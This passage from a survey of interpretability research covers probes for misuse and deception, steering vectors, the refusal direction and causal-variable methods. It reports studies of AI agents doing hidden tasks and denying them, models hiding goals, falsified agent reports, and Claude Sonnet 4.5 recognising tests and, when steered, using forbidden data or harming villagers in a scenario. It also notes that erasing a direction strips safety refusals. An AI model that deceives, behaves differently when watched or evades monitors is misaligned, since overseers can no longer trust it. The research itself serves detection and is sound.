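| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
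| Attention probe with 10-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.0% |

The simplest probe missed 99% of the long attacks because it averaged its scores over every token. If an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 10 each, and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt are code that scores −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1. The second probe avoided this problem by taking the highest moving average, but it flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts, because in a prompt of a million tokens some harmless passage is likely to score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues had the most success with a compromise that calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

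A low weighted error can hide a serious weakness. The plain attention probe's is 3.5%, but it misses seven in eight long attacks. No classifier did well when the team had Gemini disguise attacks as part of a story. The windowed probe missed 42% of these and Flash missed 21%. The team does not claim to have made much progress against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Probes and language models work better together than either does alone. In a cascade, the probe decides when its score is very high or very low, and passes the cases in between to a language model. One cascade had a lower error than Gemini Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in the public version of Gemini.

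Anthropic developed a similar system for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes this system, which uses a linear probe that reads all of Claude's layers while Claude writes a reply. Its first author, Hoagy Cunningham, was also first author of the 2023 paper on SAEs in Pythia-70M. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

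A probe that works during the reply has to judge each token, but the labels apply to whole conversations, and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. If training treated every token alike, it would penalise the probe for correctly giving the harmless beginning a low score. The team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position's loss by its averaged score z:

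weight of position t = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

τ is set to 1, so if two positions score −3 and 3, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for a low score early in a harmful conversation, but heavily penalises it for even one high score in a harmless one.

In the full system, the probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and Haiku's scores. The team ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, beginning in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to Haiku, and the full system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. It used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a language model classifier on all traffic. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it and found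 one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

Besides saving money, adding the probe to a language model classifier caught attacks that a second such classifier would have missed, because the probe and the classifier overlapped less in their mistakes than two classifiers did. The probe's main drawback was that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

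### Catching a model that deceives

The Google and Anthropic systems look for misuse by people, which a careful reader could usually recognise from the text. A probe would be more valuable for detecting deception by the model itself, because the text may not reveal it. Some evidence suggests that probes detect deception better in larger models. Boxo and colleagues found that linear probes recognised deceptive arguments no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but with 70–80% accuracy in models with more than 7 billion, and with over 90% accuracy in versions trained to reason.

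The largest test so far comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit laboratory. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Nearly all of these statements contradicted something earlier in the conversation, which made labelling easy. The team then tested the probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the one the user requested. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

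On one set of tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On a second set, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold of 1% false alarms, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a leading open model. Probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. Linear probes usually did nearly as well as more complex ones, but on Kimi K3 itself they scored 0.89, while probes that combined many tokens and layers scored 0.98.

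The team also tested the probes on lies that no reader could detect. They used eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven from other researchers and one that they trained themselves. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. The denials look alike, but only those about the model's own goal are lies. For five of the eight models, probes told them apart with an AUROC of at least 0.90. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, worked about as well, and both methods had a median AUROC of 0.91. The team had trained its own model to promote a certain company to business customers and to deny this, and the model gave the same denial to free users. Probes caught 94% of the lies to business customers but only 2% of the false denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest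 that the persona the model adopts for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, testing a model before release could miss a goal that appears only in other circumstances.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when the false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand were deceptive and the same rates applied, the probe would correctly flag about 19 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag 999. It could still serve as the first stage of a cascade, but it would miss about four-fifths of the deceptive conversations.

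Distribution shift is a problem here too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples fail after trivial changes of style. Adding examples in four other styles made them work on styles they had not encountered. But these probes detected that the model had instructions to deceive, whether or not it went on to do so. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that when a truth probe fails in a new context, a linear probe can often still find the information, and the fault lies with the training examples, which researchers can improve. The paper also reviews a harder problem, which is that models can learn to evade a probe when developers reward them for doing so.

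Better examples may be hard to get if models rarely misbehave. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples instead of an equal number raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average, both for spam and for dishonest answers. For spam, doubling the number of positive examples by adding ones written by a language model helped about as much as adding the same number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. However, spam is an easy concept, and a model's first attempt at deception may not resemble the examples in any existing dataset.

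### Whether researchers neglected probes

Researchers never stopped using probes. Kantamneni and colleagues list work from 2023 and 2024 that used them to study how models represent space and time, to detect safety-relevant properties, and to catch models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave as test cases. In this sense, probes were much less neglected than efforts to fully reverse engineer small models.

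Researchers neglected to compare SAEs with linear probes. Most papers on SAEs measured how well the latents reconstructed the activations, which is weak evidence of whether they are useful. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could name only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, with baselines of varying quality, and two in which they had not. Linear probes had been available throughout, and the tests needed only public models and SAEs. DeepMind's team eventually ran its own comparison, and the result was one of its reasons for giving SAEs a lower priority.

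The comparison is relevant to only some uses of SAEs. A probe cannot find a property that nobody has labeled, and it is hard to tell what a dense probe is detecting, as the question-mark example showed. For known risks, though, the return to probes is unusually clear. Google and Anthropic, which had led the work on SAEs, both chose probes for systems that monitor real traffic.

The lack of comparisons probably also delayed improvements to probes. Kramár and colleagues credit the attention probe to Kantamneni and colleagues, who built it as a fair baseline for SAEs. It became the starting point for the probes in Gemini. The design does not depend on SAEs, so researchers could have developed it earlier if more of them had been working on probes.

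## Steering vectors and representation engineering

A linear probe detects a property in a model by measuring how far an activation extends along some direction. Researchers can also change a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations as it generates text. This is called steering, and the added direction is a steering vector. Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by steering with an SAE latent, but other groups had been steering models since 2023 with vectors that took minutes to compute and needed no SAE.

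### How to make and use a steering vector

Suppose researchers want to control how readily a model agrees with its users. They write pairs of prompts that match except that one shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. They run the model on both and record the activations at one layer. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for pair i, the steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

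v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

When the model later works on a new prompt, they replace the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the steering, with positive values strengthening the behaviour and negative values weakening it. The later layers then process the changed residual stream, but the model's weights don't change.

Here is an example with three pairs and activations that have only two coordinates:

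| Pair | With the behaviour | With its opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 5) | (1, 6) | (2, −1) |

The average difference is (2, 0). With λ = 1.5, steering moves an activation of (0.5, 2) to (3.5, 2), and with λ = −1 it moves it to (−1.5, 2). The first coordinate rises in every pair, so its average change is positive, while the changes in the second coordinate cancel out. Steering with only the first pair's difference, (3, −1), would also push the second coordinate down, even though its average change across the pairs is zero.

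Researchers find the best layer and strength λ by trial and error. Layers near the middle of the model often work best, and the generated text deteriorates if λ is too large.

### Three approaches from 2023

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a steering vector from a single pair of short prompts, a method they called activation addition. In one example, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations near the start of a new prompt. Given the words "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings made GPT-2 XL mention them in over 90% of its completions, up from about 2%. Turner and colleagues hoped the method could bring out abilities that no prompt would. For instance,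 a model that has read eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might never write eloquent mathematics when prompted, because it has seen no examples, but might do so if researchers activated both abilities at once.

A single pair gives a noisy vector, as the example shows. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question, one followed by "A" and the other by "B". The team added the averaged vector at every position after the user's prompt.

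"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. In the 13-billion-parameter version, steering raised the average probability of answers that accept being changed by humans from 0.57 to 0.83. It had no useful effect on the questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, where the probability went from 0.63 to 0.60. Steering could also add to the effect of a prompt. When instructions encouraged made-up answers, the model chose them with a probability of 0.52, and the vector raised this to 0.87.

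*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes a research programme more than a single technique. It proposes starting from a high-level concept such as honesty and looking for it in a layer's activations as a whole, without first explaining neurons or circuits. It divides the work into reading concepts and controlling them.

"Representation Engineering" looked for a truthfulness direction by showing the model statements, asking how much truthfulness each contained, and recording the last token's activation. It then took the differences between pairs of activations and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This method needs labels only to choose a layer and to decide which end of the direction means "true". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters gave the right answer the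 highest probability 29.9% of the time. Choosing the answer that scored highest along the truthfulness direction raised accuracy to 69.8%.

Zou and colleagues concluded that the model often represented the truth internally even when it answered incorrectly, and they counted this as dishonesty. But asking the model to rate how true each answer was had already raised accuracy to 59.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better question and did not require access to the activations.

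The team listed several ways to control the model besides adding a fixed vector, which shifts activations the same way for every input. They had more success with a contrast vector, which they computed for each input by running the model with two opposing instructions. To avoid the extra runs, they could also fine-tune the model to produce the shifted activations itself.

"Representation Engineering" presented this approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. It expressed doubt that circuits could ever fully explain a network, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last-named author, later made a broader case against mechanistic interpretability.

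### One direction for refusal

Steering research continued to produce results while the labs were scaling up SAEs. In June 2024, a month after Golden Gate Claude, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. It compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions in each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

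In every model, the difference gave a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, so refusal depends on it. Adding it was enough to make the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The result was also a warning that safety training in open models was fragile.

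Neel Nanda was one of the authors, so even a leading supporter of SAEs was still working with the simpler method.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. A possible explanation, based on analysis with SAEs, is that the different kinds of refusal shared a core of latents, while each also had its own latents that affected the style of the refusal. One direction may therefore be enough to control refusal even though it does not fully describe how the model represents it.

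### Inputs that steer the wrong way

Refusal turned out to be an unusually good case for steering. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) applied the method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or opinions, in Llama 2 7B Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It examined each question separately, whereas earlier studies had mostly reported averages.

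For each question, they measured the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven strengths from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

An average can hide many such failures. If 60 questions out of 100 have a slope of 3 and the other 40 have a slope of −2, the average is 1, and the vector appears to work. Tan and colleagues found that on several datasets almost half the questions had a negative slope.

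Part of the cause was the answer format. The team had balanced the training pairs so that the behaviour appeared equally often under "A" and "B", but some vectors still worked much better when the desired answer was "A", and others when it was "B". These vectors therefore encoded something besides the behaviour.

The vectors usually still worked when the team changed the surrounding instructions, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and changed instructions. This is a problem for the method, since people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

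Researchers may at least be able to predict which vectors will fail. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. In the example above, the differences for pairs 1 and 3 have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89 with the final vector, but the difference for pair 2 has only 0.45. If most pairs were like pair 2, there would be reason to distrust the vector. Braun suggests that steering fails when no single direction closely approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

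### A test against prompting, fine-tuning and SAEs

Researchers had kept studying steering vectors but, as with probes, had rarely compared them thoroughly with the alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., January 2025) tested about a dozen methods on the same concepts. Most of the team, including Christopher Potts, were at Stanford.

Wu and colleagues used the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2, at two layers each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents. This should have favoured SAEs, since every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, which were combined with ordinary responses to make 144 labelled examples per concept. Generating the examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

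They ran two tests. In the detection test, each method had to tell texts with the concept from texts without it, including some that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the method tried to work the concept into the answer. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: how well it included the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I), and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

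score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. This stops a method from scoring well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question.

The team tried 14 strengths for each steering vector. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reported the score on the other half. The table gives averages over both models, except for full fine-tuning, which took too much compute to test on the larger model. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scored higher than an SAE latent, with ties counting as half.

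| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate against SAE | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small edit to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.741 | 89.0% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.676 | 88.8% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.615 | 82.5% | not tested |
| Learned direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
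| Difference of means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Reading direction from *Representation Engineering* | 0.127 | 45.8% | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting easily scored highest on the steering test. A language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the team placed that instruction before the user's request. Prompting's lead was wider on the larger Gemma model, where it averaged 1.07 against 0.52 for the best steering vectors. On the smaller model, the averages were 0.71 and 0.57.

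Those best vectors came from ReFT-r1, a method that the team introduced in the same paper. It learns a single direction w for both tests. To detect a concept, it computes ReLU(h · w) for every token. During training, it adds this to each activation:

h′ = h + m w, where m is the average of the k largest values of ReLU(h · w) in the text

Training adjusts the direction w to make the model more likely to write the example texts that contain the concept, so w has to both respond to the concept and cause the model to write about it.

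Among the other methods, the linear probe was one of the best at detection and one of the worst at steering. The earlier two-coordinate example of a probe for harmful prompts suggests why. Logistic regression found the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the second coordinate helps detect harmful prompts, but steering along this direction also lowers that coordinate, which has nothing to do with harmfulness. Difference of means avoids this problem, which may be why it steers better than the probe.

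SAEs did poorly on both tests, but for different reasons. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the descriptions must have been inaccurate. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance, but the same change did not improve steering. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, nearly as high as the improved SAE score. Many of the concepts seem to have been tied to particular words, so the test is less informative about abstract concepts such as deception.

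Difference of means clearly beat SAEs at detection and modestly beat them at steering, using a tiny fraction of the compute. More surprisingly, nearly all the steering methods did far worse than an ordinary prompt.

### Whether better labels rescue SAEs

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on automatic descriptions of the latents. They relabelled latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". A latent became a candidate for a topic if it fired on an unusually large share of the words in posts with that tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag.

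Jørgensen and Hansen then steered the model with these latents and scored the results as AxBench does. On several forums, SAEs performed about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench. They still scored below prompting overall, but most of the gap disappeared on the rating for including the concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. They therefore confirm AxBench's measurement but dispute what caused the low scores.

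They also say that AxBench used the same steering strength for every latent. This is probably a misunderstanding, since Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and the new SAE scores come from Stack Exchange tags, which are simpler. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, so LoRA might have too. The two studies also choose latents differently. AxBench starts with a concept and needs a latent for it, and choosing that latent with labelled data did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the latents and tags and keep the pairs that match best. Their results show that an SAE contains some good steering directions, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find it among the 50.

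The rebuttal therefore supports only part of the original case for SAEs. Training did find useful directions without labels, but Jørgensen and Hansen needed labelled data to choose latents and interpret them, so their method gives up the main attraction of SAEs. Researchers who have labelled examples of a concept can also find a direction for it without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it.

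SAEs may still help build better steering vectors. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) records how often each latent fires on examples of a desired kind of text, then combines latents into a vector that should bring the model's own firing rates closer to these. The model had to ask a question about a topic, and the vector had to control which of seven kinds of question it asked, such as one about causes or one about alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, the method beat prompting for five of the seven kinds, one of the few results in which steering wins. However, it required at least 10,000 examples of each kind, and Morise reports the best result from a range of steering strengths, which favours steering.

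### Side effects

AxBench checked only whether steered answers remained fluent and relevant. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for a wider range of damage on the same two Gemma models. It measured general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, as well as text quality.

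On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. The most effective methods learned their vectors by training, and the damage generally increased with the strength of steering. One learned method raised the concept rating on the larger model by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but lowered the normalised side-effect measures by 0.12 on average. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to other languages, steering often remained effective but harmed fluency and relevance more.

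They still see a use for steering, because its strength is adjustable and it can make a model express a concept more strongly than a prompt can. Whether these benefits justify the damage depends on the task. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAE steering, call it "controlled damage" and think it is better suited to research than to products.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening one behaviour might also strengthen a second, even though strengthening the second weakened the first. But it was possible to predict before steering which behaviours would change most and in which direction. Developers could use these predictions to decide what to test.

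### Steering as an experiment

Prompting competes well with steering when the aim is to make a model talk about baseball. It is much less useful for finding out how a model would behave if it did not suspect a test, because telling the model that a situation is real may make it more suspicious. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised safety tests and said so. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

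Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers steered the model to suppress its internal representations of being tested. One of these representations was an SAE latent for fake or suspicious content, which had become more active on such tests during training. Tim Hua, who was working on a similar project, notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic also used vectors derived from contrasting prompts in the same investigation, such as statements that a scenario was fictional or real.

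In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and could improve its results by using private data marked "Do Not Use". It refused without steering, but with the latent suppressed it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. In another, the model was running a mine that was poisoning villagers' water. Without steering, it pointed out that the scenario looked like a test and declined to continue, but when steered it kept maximising production.

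Across many such scenarios, suppressing these representations made unethical behaviour more common. The trend was noisy, and the model did not misbehave more often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 in any of the experiments. Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to its target, which could account for some of the increase. To check whether the representations mattered without steering, Anthropic collected 1,000 responses to 100 test prompts from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four such latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explains a small part of the model's good behaviour. It added that this need not involve deception, because noticing a test might remind the model of its principles.

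Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere also found a use for steering during training. *Persona Vectors* (2025) uses differences of means to find directions for traits such as malice, sycophancy and making things up. Models fine-tuned on data that encouraged one of these traits picked up less of it when the team added the trait's vector during training. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the weights had to change less to produce it.

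The problem that led Anthropic to steer Sonnet 4.5 remains. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

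## Locating causal variables with labelled interventions

Steering can show that a direction influences what a model writes, but not that the model normally uses this direction to store information. To test whether it does, researchers can write a guess about how the model reaches its answer as a short algorithm with named intermediate quantities, or causal variables. They then search the activations for each variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

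### Swapping an intermediate result

Potts explains the approach with an arithmetic example. Suppose a model correctly answers 16 to "2 * (3 + 5) =". Researchers guess that it first computes the inner sum, 8, and stores it in a certain activation. They run the model on a second problem, "3 * (2 + 1) =", whose inner sum is 3, and copy that activation into the run on the first problem. If the guess is right, the model should now compute 2 × 3 and answer 6.

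An interchange intervention is activation patching with an exact prediction of the model's output. It copies an activation from a run on one problem, the source, into a run on another, the base. Suppose the base has an outer factor of 2 and an inner value of 8, giving 16, while the source has 3 for both, giving 9. If the activation holds the inner value, the patched model should compute 2 × 3 and answer 6. If it holds the outer factor, the model should compute 3 × 8 and answer 24. If it holds the final answer, the model should say 9, and if it holds nothing relevant, the answer should stay at 16. Since 6 is not the answer to either problem, the model is unlikely to produce it by accident.

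Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of problems and make the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the model and the algorithm give the same output.

### Learning which direction to swap

Early versions of the method swapped whole neurons, which fails when a variable is spread over neurons that also store other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns a subspace, meaning one or more directions in activation space, and swaps only what lies in it:

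b ← b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the base activation and s is the source activation. The rows of the matrix R are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, so Rb and Rs are the two activations' coordinates in it. Rᵀ maps the difference between these coordinates back to the full activation space. The part of b outside the subspace stays the same.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. It computes h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Their activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to "true". Copying only h₁ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer is still "false". The network stores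 its first input along the direction R = (0.94, 0.34), which involves both coordinates. With this R, Rb is 0 and Rs is 1, so the formula adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base. This gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer is "true".

In a real model nobody knows R in advance, so DAS finds it by gradient descent, adjusting R until the model's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. The model's weights stay fixed. Researchers still choose the layer, the token and the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the number of directions, and applied it to Alpaca, a chat model from Stanford.

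The first test of DAS used a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The network should answer "true" if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or if neither does, as in (A, B, C, D). The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, DAS found subspaces for these two results with an accuracy of up to 100%, while a search through groups of neurons reached 60% and chance was 50%. When DAS searched for the identity of the first object instead, its accuracy never exceeded 55%, so the method does not succeed for every hypothesis about what a network stores.

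A perfect score doesn't prove that a model computed the variable. In BERT, DAS also perfectly located a variable for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But a second search split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the model may have been storing the two words there without working out how they were related. The same kind of split failed in the network that compared pairs, which is better evidence that it had computed the comparison.

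### A benchmark for finding variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared DAS with other methods on the same variables. One half of the benchmark covers finding circuits. The other half supplies an algorithm for each task and pairs of inputs to swap between, and keeps only inputs that the model answers correctly. The benchmark scores newly submitted methods on a private test set.

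The pairs of base and source questions have to separate variables that normally change together. In one task, the base question asks for the colour of a brown box, with the options A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). The model might first find the position of the right answer, the fourth, and then look up its letter. Suppose the source question labels its options Q, R, S and T, and its right answer is second. Replacing the base question's position with the source's should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question, while replacing the letter should make it answer R.

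DAS learns its directions from the labelled pairs. The other methods start with fixed units and use the pairs only to learn which units to swap. The units were SAE latents from public collections such as Gemma Scope, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or individual coordinates of the activation. As a crude baseline, the team also swapped the whole activation. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer for four variables in Llama 3.1 8B.

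| Units swapped | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | Carried 1 in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 91% | 84% | 65% | 83% |
| Plain coordinates | 73% | 82% | 58% | 80% |
| Principal components | 74% | 83% | 56% | 74% |
| SAE latents | 65% | 67% | 55% | 72% |
| Whole activation | 68% | 72% | 45% | 62% |

DAS came first on all four, though sometimes by very little. Mueller and colleagues did not find this surprising, since only DAS builds its directions from labels. The SAE result is harder to explain this way, because SAE latents and plain coordinates had the same help from labels. The latents still did worse than the coordinates on every variable in the table, and worse than swapping everything on both kinds of multiple-choice question.

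Mueller and colleagues use "neurons" in these tasks to mean plain coordinates of the residual stream. SAE latents had easily beaten this weak baseline in the 2024 comparison of circuits. The two results are compatible because smaller circuits scored better on the earlier test, while swapping fewer units does not raise MIB's accuracy score. As in AxBench, SAEs did badly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

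Atticus Geiger, who led the work on DAS, was also joint first author of MIB. That is a reason to treat DAS's lead with some caution, but it matters much less for the comparison between latents and coordinates. The other authors were mostly from universities and none listed an affiliation with a leading AI company, so MIB is not evidence that those companies had returned to the method.

No method convincingly located the carried 1 in two-digit addition. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 to the tens column, replacing that carry with the zero carry from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. Such swaps worked no better than chance in Gemma 2 2B and showed only faint signs of success in Llama. These results don't show whether the models do not carry at all or store the carry in a form that these methods cannot isolate.

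### Subspaces that the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can create a variable instead of finding one. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate has no effect on the output. The second would affect it but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

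Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap appears completely successful even though it did not change the third coordinate. It worked because the first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the swap transferred part of that difference to the second coordinate, which no ordinary input activates.

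In GPT-2 small, each MLP compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 output coordinates, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and applied DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in an MLP that had seemed unimportant for the task. Swapping along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, although swapping the MLP's entire activation slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same sort of check. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 141%, so the model usually favoured the wrong name, and the reduction was still 128% after they removed the corresponding part.

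In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger, Potts and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion" and called these effects facts about how networks work. They applied the same check to the toy network's third coordinate, which plainly carries the signal. After the removal, the swap produced 1.8 instead of 5, losing 80% of its effect, so the check rejects a good direction.

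That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. With rescaling, the good direction gives 5 again, but so does the bad one. Without it, the bad direction keeps 40% of its effect and the good one keeps 20%. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. This is weak evidence about GPT-2, where an MLP has hundreds of output coordinates instead of one. Makelov and colleagues had also acknowledged that the labels are artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden layer swaps them.

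Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues also disagreed about what counts as a finding. The suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the search had found nothing, and noted that they had seen accuracies of about 85% in Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a part that shifts the model's preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

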